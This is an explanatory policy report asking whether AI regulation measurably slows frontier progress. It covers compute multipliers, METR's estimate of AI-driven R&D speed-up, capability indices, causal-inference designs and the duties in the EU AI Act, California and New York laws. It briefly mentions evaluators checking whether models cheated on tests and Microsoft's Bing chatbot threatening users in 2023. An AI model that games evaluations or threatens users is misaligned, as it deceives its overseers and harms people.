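# Does AI regulation measurably slow progress at the frontier?

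## What frontier progress is and which laws touch it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and governments have begun to regulate them. The European Union has its AI Act, China has rules on generative AI services, California and New York have state laws, and successive US presidents have issued executive orders. People disagree about whether any of this slows the technology down, and those on different sides often mean different things by "slow". A law can delay a model's release to customers without delaying its completion. It can also cost a company money and change little else.

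### What drives progress

Developers make models more capable partly by spending more computation on training, the process in which a model's internal numbers adjust to fit very large amounts of data, and partly by finding methods that get more out of the same computation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes the two as a product:

effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

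Anthropic calls an improvement in algorithms or model design a "compute multiplier". With a multiplier of two, the new method matches what the old one would have achieved with twice the computation. Progress also depends on data, including data other than web text. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this has driven gains in coding and mathematics because software can check the answers in those fields.

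Researchers discover the multipliers, but testing their ideas also takes compute. Cotra assumes, for simplicity, that researchers' labour and experiment compute matter about equally. Under that assumption, if experiment compute stays fixed, the pace of algorithmic progress scales with the square root of labour, so quadrupling labour doubles the pace.

Suppose compliance work took a tenth of every researcher's time and changed nothing else. Algorithmic progress would slow by about 5% (the square root of 0.9 is roughly 0.95), and overall progress by perhaps 3%, since training compute would keep growing as before. Cutting a developer's total computing power by the same proportion would slow progress more, because computing power is used in both training and experiments. These numbers are crude and depend heavily on the equal weighting, but a compute cap would probably still have the larger effect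 under other reasonable weightings.

AI now does some of this work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent several months studying Anthropic's data to find out how much AI was speeding up research there. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before (with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI's contribution probably explained most of the gain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which makes the evidence hard for outsiders to check.

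Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, calculated what a doubling of speed would require. Training compute did not supply the extra speed, so the multipliers had to grow more than twice as fast. They would have to grow three times as fast if they had supplied half of the earlier growth, or two and a half times as fast if they had supplied two thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty, which under the square-root rule requires four to nine times as much research labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the figure today is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

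The result is a loop in which more capability gives more research labour, which increases total research effort, which in turn increases capability (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). Davidson thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop such gains early, but not the view that it will limit them later. The benefits of some algorithms may also appear only at larger scales of training. If so, a legal limit on the size of training runs would slow progress in algorithms as well as growth in compute.

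Law could act on each of these inputs, though some are easier to regulate than others. Computation needs chips, buildings and electricity, all of which a government can count, tax, license or withhold. Privacy and copyright law affect data. Immigration rules affect who does the research, and compliance duties affect how those people spend their time. Ideas are harder to regulate. A law affects AI that works on AI research only if the law covers what a developer does in-house before selling anything.

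### The life of a model

A model begins as a set of small experiments. Once researchers have settled on a design, the developer commits to a large training run and then does further training, much of it reinforcement learning. The company then has a working model that no customer has seen, and it can use that model to write code and run experiments, which is called internal use.

Testing overlaps with it. The company's own staff test the model, and outsiders may too. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The US government also tests models before release, through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's survey of frontier AI laws, lists CAISI's early-access agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft,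 xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. One of METR's standard evaluations involves about 1,000 runs, which could in theory finish in a day. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks, because software breaks and people have to check whether the model cheated.

The developer then releases the model, either to everyone or to selected users, and meanwhile uses it to help build its successor. A legal duty that applies at release therefore takes effect when the developer already has the model and can use it. Delaying the release can still hold up the next generation indirectly, for example by reducing the revenue available for computation or the developer's experience with customers.

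This report distinguishes two frontiers. The internal frontier is the most capable model that exists inside any developer, released or not. The public frontier is the most capable model that outside customers can use. Anthropic's Mythos illustrates the gap between them. In April 2026 the company released it only to selected organisations, while most customers had access only to older models. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. No law required the restriction, so a late or partial release is not always an effect of regulation.

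The gap also changes what the data seem to show. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Mowshowitz thinks recent internal models rule out that reading, since including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. That difference is small compared with METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so it is weak evidence on its own. But it illustrates how a law that held back releases could make progress look slower from outside while work inside the companies continued at full speed.

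### How capability is scored

A single benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, becomes less useful for measuring progress as models approach full marks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calls for a capability value C for each model and a difficulty value D for each benchmark; benchmarks also differ in how steeply scores rise with capability, a slope that one may write as a. The expected score is then

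score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A much stronger model scores close to 100%, so the benchmark can't distinguish it from even stronger models. Epoch fits all the capability and difficulty values together, so a model's capability estimate can shift slightly when new results come in, even if nobody has retested it.

The index has arbitrary units and no maximum. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as large an advance as one from 140 to 150, so the slope of scores over time indicates how fast progress is. However, developers can tune their models to popular benchmarks, and a specialised model can score low overall while excelling in its own field. Anthropic uses its own version of the index, with hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, and METR's public figures for Anthropic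 are based on it. Scores from Anthropic's version are not directly comparable with Epoch's, according to online notes titled *Epoch AI*.

METR's task time horizon uses a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes a person. METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each one takes. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success against human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this isn't how long a model can work alone, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. GPT-5's chance of success also varied among tasks of about that length. It always succeeded at roughly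 a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The two measures roughly move together. When Epoch launched its index, a 5-point gain went with about a doubling of the time horizon, so the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would correspond to four doublings, or a factor of sixteen. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024.

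However, the same proportional increase in task length can add very different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This alone can change the slope of a trend in time horizons, and an analyst might mistakenly attribute the change to a law that took effect at the same time.

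Recent models have also outgrown the original tasks, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours with that set as unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November 2026, added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, Newsroom America reports. Models did worse on the judgment tasks. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Most of the measurements therefore cover work that software can check, and they are less informative about the choice of research directions, where a slowdown or a speed-up could matter just as much.

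### The laws and orders

Eight measures recur in the debate. The table gives their position in December 2026.

| Measure | Key date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), EU | In application since May 2018 | In force |
| Interim Measures for generative AI services, China | In effect since August 2023 | In force |
| Executive Order 14110, US | President Biden signed it in October 2023 | No longer in force; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
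| AI Act, EU | Enacted in June 2024 | In force in stages; duties on general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |
| SB 1047, California | The legislature passed it in August 2024 | Never law; Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 |
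| Executive Order 14409, US | President Trump signed it in June 2026 | In force, with a voluntary framework |

The GDPR is a privacy law that predates the current generation of AI, but its effects have had years to appear, while most measures aimed at frontier models have been in place for only months. CSIS also observes that the heaviest state proposals failed and that lighter ones, close to what the industry already did, became law. SB 53's effects are therefore weak evidence of what SB 1047 would have done.

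The June 2026 federal order invites developers to show the government powerful models before release. It gives officials no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The administration had finalised the framework by 3 August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). A further order and an accord with industry followed on 29 September, when the vice president spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

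### Three rival answers

Many critics of regulation believe that it slows frontier progress itself. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Some people who fear rapid progress agree that regulation slows it, and want strong rules for that reason. Mowshowitz, for example, counts stopping the laboratories among the ways to avert disaster. On this view, a law lowers the rate of progress by making training runs smaller, reducing the time for research, or limiting what a company may do with a model it has not released. The technology then falls further and further behind where it would have been without the law.

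A more modest position is that regulation raises companies' costs and affects when and where they release models, but does not slow progress at the internal frontier. Companies hire lawyers, write safety documents and perhaps launch later in stricter jurisdictions, while training continues on the same schedule. Small firms might struggle with the paperwork. Complaints about a patchwork of state laws fit this position, since they are mostly about the burden of compliance.

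Others expect regulation to have no effect on progress, or to help it. A law that requires developers to do what they already do changes little. CSIS argues that national legislation modelled on the state laws could end the patchwork, reduce the risks of misuse and raise trust in American technology abroad. Greater trust might even speed up frontier progress by bringing in customers, whose revenue would help fund new training runs.

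## How a legal effect on capability progress could be measured

To choose between these answers, one needs an estimate of something nobody can observe. The effect of a law at time t is

effect(t) = capability with the law(t) − capability without the law(t)

and history supplies only the path with the law. Researchers have to estimate the other path, the counterfactual, from something else, such as the trend before the law or the progress of developers outside its reach. Nearly all public scores are for released models, so estimates based on them concern only the public frontier.

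### One-off delay or slowdown

Suppose that without any law a developer finishes a new generation of models every six months, and that each generation adds 7.5 points to a capability index, or 15 points a year. One law delays all work once, by three months, while another makes all work 20% slower, so that each generation takes seven and a half months.

| Generation | No law | One-off delay of 3 months | 20% slowdown |
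|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 6 | Month 9 (3 behind) | Month 7.5 (1.5 behind) |
| 2 | Month 12 | Month 15 (3 behind) | Month 15 (3 behind) |
| 3 | Month 18 | Month 21 (3 behind) | Month 22.5 (4.5 behind) |
| 4 | Month 24 | Month 27 (3 behind) | Month 30 (6 behind) |
| 5 | Month 30 | Month 33 (3 behind) | Month 37.5 (7.5 behind) |

The second generation arrives in month 15 under either law, so that date alone is not enough to tell a one-off delay from a slowdown. The difference is large by the fifth generation, but reaching it takes about three years.

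The same legal duty can cause either a fixed delay or a lasting slowdown. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, and a new law requires a month of testing for each one. If the developer builds the next model during the test, each release comes a month late, but the delay never grows. If the developer can't start the next model until the test ends, the cycle lengthens to seven months, which slows the pace of releases by about 14%.

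Measuring the lag in months is safer than measuring it in points, because the point gap from a fixed delay is proportional to how fast the index is rising. If progress sped up from 15 points a year to 30, the gap from a three-month delay would grow from 3.75 points to 7.5, and someone watching only the scores might conclude that the law was doing more and more damage.

### Before and after

The simplest design uses a single series of capability scores. An analyst fits one line to the scores before the law and another to those after it, and attributes the change in slope to the law. This works only if the earlier trend would have continued without the law.

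For frontier AI, it is hard to establish the trend before a law took effect. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four capability measures and compared how well each predicted later scores. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) and one for the rest. Several accelerating curves also did well, though, and Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. Extended by two or three years, these curves give quite different estimates of progress without the law.

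Some forecasts differ even more. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves and projects a plateau in the near future, while METR's exponential trend keeps rising. If progress leveled off after a law, an analyst using the S-curve as a baseline would find no effect, while one using METR's trend would find a severe slowdown. Progress had not plateaued by June 2026, when the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI.

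A break in the trend also has many possible causes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines benchmarks in much the same way as the index, finds that progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, two months before the EU enacted its AI Act. A mechanical before-and-after comparison might therefore suggest that the Act nearly doubled the pace of AI progress. The likelier cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which itself involved several changes, since developers were also using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. If a slowdown happened to coincide with a harmless law, the same comparison could wrongly attribute a large loss of progress to that law.

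False alarms are common too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests its method on artificial data. When the simulated pace of progress doubled, the method typically detected the change within two to three months. When the pace did not change, the method still indicated an acceleration 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. The test covered accelerations, but searching for slowdowns in similarly noisy data would probably have the same problem.

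Laws can also affect the measurements directly. Epoch points out that more frequent releases alone can look like faster progress. If compliance costs led a company to combine three small launches into one, the measured slope might change even if the company's capabilities did not. Agreement between two indices doesn't entirely rule out such measurement errors. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks depend partly on the models of the day, so a shared measurement artefact might explain why both Epoch's index and METR's time horizon sped up in 2024.

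### Comparing developers

A comparison group helps with anything that affects everybody, such as a new training method. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change among developers outside the law from the change among developers under it:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

If the average for affected developers rose from 140 to 150 while the average for the others rose from 130 to 144, the law's estimated effect is 10 − 14, or −4 points. The two groups don't have to start at the same level. *MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) lists three crucial assumptions: both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, nobody acted on the law in advance, and the law had no effect on the comparison group.

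Whether two groups move in parallel depends partly on the units. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives the example of wages, which can move in parallel in money terms but not in logarithms. Time horizons have the same problem. Suppose one developer's horizon grows from one hour to two while another's grows from four to eight. Both have doubled, so they moved in parallel in logarithms, but an analyst working in hours would find that the second grew by three hours more and might attribute that difference to a law.

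A comparison group is hard to find. The leading American companies sell in Europe and do business in California, so laws in both places can apply to them. Chinese developers are outside some of those laws, but they face Chinese rules and American restrictions on chips. Smaller developers may fall below a law's size threshold, but they can catch up by copying methods that the leaders had to discover, so there is little reason to expect the two groups to progress at the same rate even without the law.

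Companies usually know about a law long before it applies. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began fourteen months after its enactment. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) shows that the error in a difference-in-differences estimate equals the effect of acting early, provided the groups compared would have followed parallel trends had nobody decided on the policy. If preparing for the duties had already lowered developers' capability scores by 2 points when the duties began, the study would understate the slowdown by 2 points. If developers had instead rushed out a model before the deadline and started 2 points higher, the study would overstate the slowdown by 2 points. An analyst could count from the date of enactment, but the "after" period would then include more than a year in which the duties did not bind.

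Effects on the comparison group cause a similar error. In a simulation of a related design, *Three's a crowd* (2026) puts the bias at the size of the spillover times the share of the comparison group it reaches, with the sign reversed. Suppose that in the example above the law had also reduced the gains of half of the "unaffected" developers by 2 points each. Without the law, the comparison group's average would have risen by 15 points instead of 14, so the true effect on the affected group would be −5, but the study would report −4. A larger sample would not fix this. Such spillovers seem likely in AI because developers learn from one another's published methods and released models. A company may also apply the strictest jurisdiction's rules everywhere because one process is cheaper than several.

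*Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) offers one way to handle spillovers without knowing exactly how the effect spreads. But it defines the parallel path as the one developers would follow with no direct or indirect exposure to the law, and it is hard to name a frontier developer with no exposure to American and European rules.

Synthetic control builds a comparison when no single developer is a good match for the one affected by the law. The analyst takes a weighted average of unaffected developers, choosing weights that add up to one so that the average follows the affected developer's progress before the law. The estimated effect is any gap that opens between the two afterwards. The method suits events that affect a few large units, such as cities or countries (Abadie 2021, in *Synthetic Controls*), and frontier AI seems similar because it has only a few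 large developers.

A synthetic control is a weighted average of comparison units, so it can't exceed the highest of them. A textbook chapter, *Synthetic Control*, warns of substantial bias when the affected unit lies outside the range of its comparisons, as the leading developer does by definition. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, it scored 150 on Epoch's index. The best models from other companies were Grok 4 at about 147 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at about 146, so no weighted average of them could reach 150. The method also needs many comparison units and a long record from before the law, and Abadie's *Using Synthetic Controls* (2021) cautions that applying it without regard to the context and data can give misleading estimates.

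The small number of frontier companies limits every design of this sort. A common check is to pretend that the law applied to each unaffected developer in turn, then compare those estimates with the real one. With one affected developer and five others, the real estimate would be the largest one time in six by luck alone. Meeting the usual 5% standard would take at least twenty developers, however big the effect. *Inference with few treated units* (2025) belongs to a technical literature on this problem, but better statistical methods can't increase the number of frontier companies. OpenAI made ten of the thirteen models that set a record on Epoch's index between September 2024 and June 2026, so one bad half-year there could be mistaken for the effect of a law.

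### Evidence from companies' behaviour

Some laws apply only above a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation measured in operations (FLOP). If developers shrink their training runs to stay under it, an unusually large number of runs should fall just below the threshold, a pattern economists call bunching. An analyst can estimate how many runs to expect there by fitting a smooth curve to the number of runs at other sizes. If the curve predicts five runs just under the threshold and there are twelve, about seven appear to have been shrunk to avoid the law.

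Bunching just below a legal threshold is evidence of the law's effect only if nothing else would cause training runs to cluster there. There are few very large runs, companies often keep their size secret, and data centre capacity might also explain why several are similar in size. A developer determined to have the best model will probably exceed the threshold anyway, so bunching may reveal more about the companies trailing that developer. Even a clear result would show only that some runs were smaller, and the analyst would still have to estimate how much capability was lost.

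Event studies use investors' reactions to a legal announcement. The analyst estimates how a company's shares would have moved with the market that day and subtracts that from the actual movement. If the shares fell by 2% when the market's rise implied a gain of 1%, the abnormal return is −3%. This works only if the news is a surprise and no other important news comes out that day. On 29 September 2026, President Trump's executive order and the accord with industry came out together, so their effects could not be separated using share prices.

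Alphabet and Meta also have large businesses besides frontier AI. More fundamentally, share prices follow expected profits, so a law that kept new competitors out could raise a leading company's share price while slowing the technology, and one that raised costs could do the opposite. Researchers can apply the same approach to release dates around a legal announcement, which are a more direct measure of progress, but they need to know the companies' original planned dates.

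The companies know those dates, and developers' testimony is the most direct evidence about the internal frontier, but they also have reasons to distort it. A company that is lobbying against a law may blame it for a delay that had technical causes, while one that wants to look responsible may say that compliance was easy. Written records might be better, but they may not exist. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. The paper also notes that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023.

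An internal schedule would be much more convincing than a later statement if it was drawn up before anyone expected the law. Outside testers could also help. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani proposes that companies publish outside test results along with the time and access the testers had. Those details would at least show how much of a delay was spent on testing.

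### How large an effect would show up

Suppose an analyst had none of these problems: a straight trend, a known starting date and nothing else changing. Random scatter in the scores would still hide small effects. The following calculation is illustrative. An index rises by 15 points a year, someone reads it every quarter, and the readings scatter around the trend with a standard deviation (σ) of 2 points. The analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting a real slowdown, using a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The uncertainty in each slope, its standard error (SE), is

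SE = σ / √(sum of (t − average t)²)

where t is the time of each reading in years. The smallest change in slope that the test can reliably detect is

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(SE before² + SE after²)

Eight quarterly readings cover two years, and the squared distances of their dates from the average date, in years, sum to 2.625. Each slope then has a standard error of 2/√2.625, or 1.23 points a year. With two years on each side of the law, the difference between the slopes has a standard error of 1.75. Multiplying that by 2.8, the sum of 1.96 for the 5% standard and 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection, gives 4.9 points a year. The test would probably miss any change smaller than this, which is about 33% of the original pace.

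With only one year of data after the law, there are four later readings. The sum of squared deviations of their dates from the mean falls to 0.3125, and the standard error of their slope rises to 3.58 points a year. The combined standard error is 3.79, so the smallest detectable change is 10.6 points a year, or about 71%.

The real index is less noisy. Epoch's fitted line for record-setting models since September 2024 rises by 14.2 points a year, and the thirteen models scatter around it by about 1.16 points.

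| | Illustrative index | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Rise per year | 15 points | 14.2 points |
| Scatter | 2 points | 1.16 points |
| Smallest detectable slowdown, two years before and two after | 33% | 20% |
| Smallest detectable slowdown, two years before and one after | 71% | 43% |

The figures for the real index are probably optimistic. They assume that readings are independent, but successive models often share a design, and the four record-setting models from June to November 2025 all fell on or slightly below the trend line. The current trend was also less than a year old when the EU's duties on general-purpose models began, so there aren't two years of comparable data from before that law applied to them.

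One-off delays are also hard to detect. If the slope stays the same and there are two years of readings on each side of the delay, the smallest detectable drop on Epoch's index is about 3.3 points, or nearly three months of progress. The 30-day review window in the June 2026 federal order is far too short to detect, even if it delayed every developer's releases by the full 30 days.

A study that finds "no measurable effect" may have had little chance of detecting one. If a study with two years of data before and after a law estimated zero change in the slope of Epoch's index, the 95% confidence interval would still run from a 14% slowdown to a 14% speed-up. A 14% slowdown that lasted five years would leave the frontier more than eight months behind. With only one year of data after the law, the interval would be about 30% either way.

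There may never be enough data to detect very small effects. The first section's rough example, in which compliance took a tenth of researchers' time, implied a slowdown of about 3%. Detecting that would take about seven years of quarterly readings before the law and another seven after it. The trend would also have to stay steady throughout, and it has already changed once since 2023. But the effect of a law that halved the pace of progress would probably be detectable within a year if nothing offset it.

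Higher spending might well offset a law's effect on progress. Stanford HAI reports that AI investment had passed $1 trillion by November 2026. If a law took 3 points a year off the index while extra spending added 3, the slope would not change and the law would appear not to have slowed progress. Epoch's own work includes a null result that is hard to interpret. The fourth of its capability measures, based on unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration in 2024. This may be because developers had not trained for such tasks, but Epoch also had only about a year of earlier data and warned that the test had limited statistical power.

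### The dispute over proof

When the data can't settle a question, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. In AI policy, the argument over that burden has mostly been about harm. Opponents of California's SB 1047, including Governor Newsom, objected that it targeted future risks nobody had observed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes an "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report: early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed.

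Casper and colleagues argue that a high standard of proof is not neutral, because the evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Researchers study what is easy to measure, so they find openly offensive model outputs more readily than subtle bias. An unprecedented disaster leaves no data until it happens; the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded. Much of the research also comes from the companies that regulation would affect, or from academics they have funded. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years.

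They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how developers do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They think ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those produce the missing information. Their fifteen proposals include documenting computing resources, reporting incidents, and registering frontier systems even if the developer never deploys them externally. They answer the objection that this is burdensome by saying that the major developers have already promised to do the most demanding parts. They answer the worry that it would lead to heavier rules later by saying that legislators would still have to find the new information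 persuasive.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue for a higher standard in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, not to Casper and colleagues. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but think it needs a stronger justification because it restricts people before anyone knows that the harm will occur. It also burdens a tool's makers and honest users for harm that someone else would do. They expect that governments would need ever stricter rules to contain frontier capabilities, because competitors can match them within months. Their historical example is encryption. The US government restricted its export for fear of criminals but later gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. They would rather build resilience, for instance by helping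 hospitals find flaws in their own software or by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The two sides are closer than they may appear. Kapoor and Narayanan support transparency requirements, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. Their earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, makes reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. The two sides disagree mainly over substantive rules. The argument from biased evidence is weaker there, as Casper and colleagues largely concede, because bias is a good reason to distrust reassuring studies but doesn't show that a particular restriction would work.

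The demand for proof should apply to both sides. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* describes opponents of early regulation as saying that it is likely to stifle innovation, but the calculations above suggest that this prediction would be very hard to confirm for modest laws. Someone who rejects a restriction because the harm it is meant to prevent is unproven can't assume that the restriction slows progress.

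Some of the process rules would make that effect easier to estimate. A register of unreleased models, with dates and computing resources, would be the first systematic record of frontier development inside companies. Governments would need to start collecting this data a year or two before they restrict anything, to have a baseline for comparison.

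## What the laws require during training, internal use and release

Statistical tests need years of data, but the texts of the laws are available now and limit what effects are possible. A law can slow development directly only if it applies while a company is training a model or using it internally. A legal text shows what a government could make companies do, but not whether they obey it or what they would have done anyway.

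The duties differ in strength. The weakest is paperwork, which requires the developer to write, publish or report something but lets it proceed whatever the document contains. A condition requires the developer to meet some standard before proceeding, though the developer usually judges whether it has. A veto allows a public authority to stop the developer.

| Law | Training | Internal use | Release |
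|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Paperwork, for models intended for the EU market | Probably nothing for research use, but disputed | Condition, with a veto after release |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Condition | Condition | Condition |
| SB 53, California | Paperwork | Paperwork | Paperwork |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Paperwork | Paperwork | Paperwork |
| SB 1047, California (never law) | Condition | Condition | Condition |

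No law in the table lets an official refuse permission for a training run. The only conditions on training are in a voluntary code and a bill the governor vetoed.

### The AI Act's research exemptions

Two paragraphs of the EU AI Act exempt much of a frontier developer's work. Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

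The first exemption depends on purpose and can last indefinitely, so a university could use an experimental model for years without the Act applying. The second ends at release. A company that uses an unreleased model to build its next commercial product would struggle to rely on the first exemption, because its purpose isn't solely scientific. The Act's introductory text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 25*, supports this by exempting "product-oriented" research separately, and only until the product is on the market or in service.

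Whether the Act covers internal use therefore depends on whether a company can put a model into service without selling it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that it can. On its reading, the Act starts to apply once a company deploys a system internally, or once people in the EU, who could include the company's own staff, use the system's output. Article 2(8) would then exempt only work done before any deployment, internal or external.

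According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can count as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that screened customers' accounts would probably qualify. A model that designed experiments for its successor is harder to classify, because its work is essential to a future product that no customer has received yet. A laboratory in San Francisco could also argue that a model used only by its staff there has never reached the EU market. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. China's generative AI rules are clearer, since they exclude systems that a company doesn't offer to the public.

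### The AI Act's duties on frontier models

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training used more than a set amount of computation. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large runs well ahead, so the duty can arise before training finishes or even starts. The Commission has no say over whether the run goes ahead. The developer may argue that the model isn't dangerous enough to be classed as a systemic risk, and training can continue while officials decide.

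The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to the annotated text published by the Future of Life Institute. A developer with no plans to sell a model in Europe could therefore argue that it had nothing to report.

Articles 53 to 55 contain the remaining duties. Developers must document how they built the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Those based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. For models with systemic risk, developers must also run evaluations that include adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

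Some of these duties affect training even though they formally apply at release. The copyright policy has to respect rights holders who have opted out, and a company can't easily remove a book from a model after training on it, so it has to decide what to exclude when it collects the data. This is probably the Act's clearest effect on an input to progress, but it applies only to models intended for Europe, and the Act doesn't limit how much computation a developer uses.

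### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice describes one way to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and developers can show compliance by other means. Euronews (2026) reports that most leading Western developers signed, but Meta did not.

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has the strongest language on development of any measure now in operation. Signatories commit to proceed with a model's development, release or use only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Read literally, this commitment could halt a training run, but each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to some requirements. For most risks, it must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and add a safety margin. If the risks turn out to be unacceptable,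 the Code's specific instructions are to withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again. They don't include stopping training, though a company might have to stop to meet the general commitment.

Testing during training is fairly light. The company runs simple automated evaluations at trigger points it chooses, such as set amounts of training computation. The Code requires a full risk assessment at least before release, and again when something important changes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also describes the full process as coming before major deployment decisions. According to the Commission's guidelines, as quoted by PPC Land, a model's life begins at the start of the large pre-training run. The small experiments in which researchers find new compute multipliers come earlier, so these duties barely affect them.

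The Code's deadlines don't require much waiting either. A company has to complete its safety framework, which describes how it manages risk, at least two weeks before release, but it can reuse an existing framework for a new model. The report on the model itself is due by the release date, though a company acting in good faith can send the full version up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim one. Incident reports are due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

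The Code would still give officials some view of frontier development inside companies. In the model report, a company has to explain how it has used the model to develop other models and which techniques it plans to use over the next six months. CSET thinks the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. But most of the additional work is assessment, security and documentation.

### California and New York

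SB 53 applies to companies that have trained or started to train a frontier model, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

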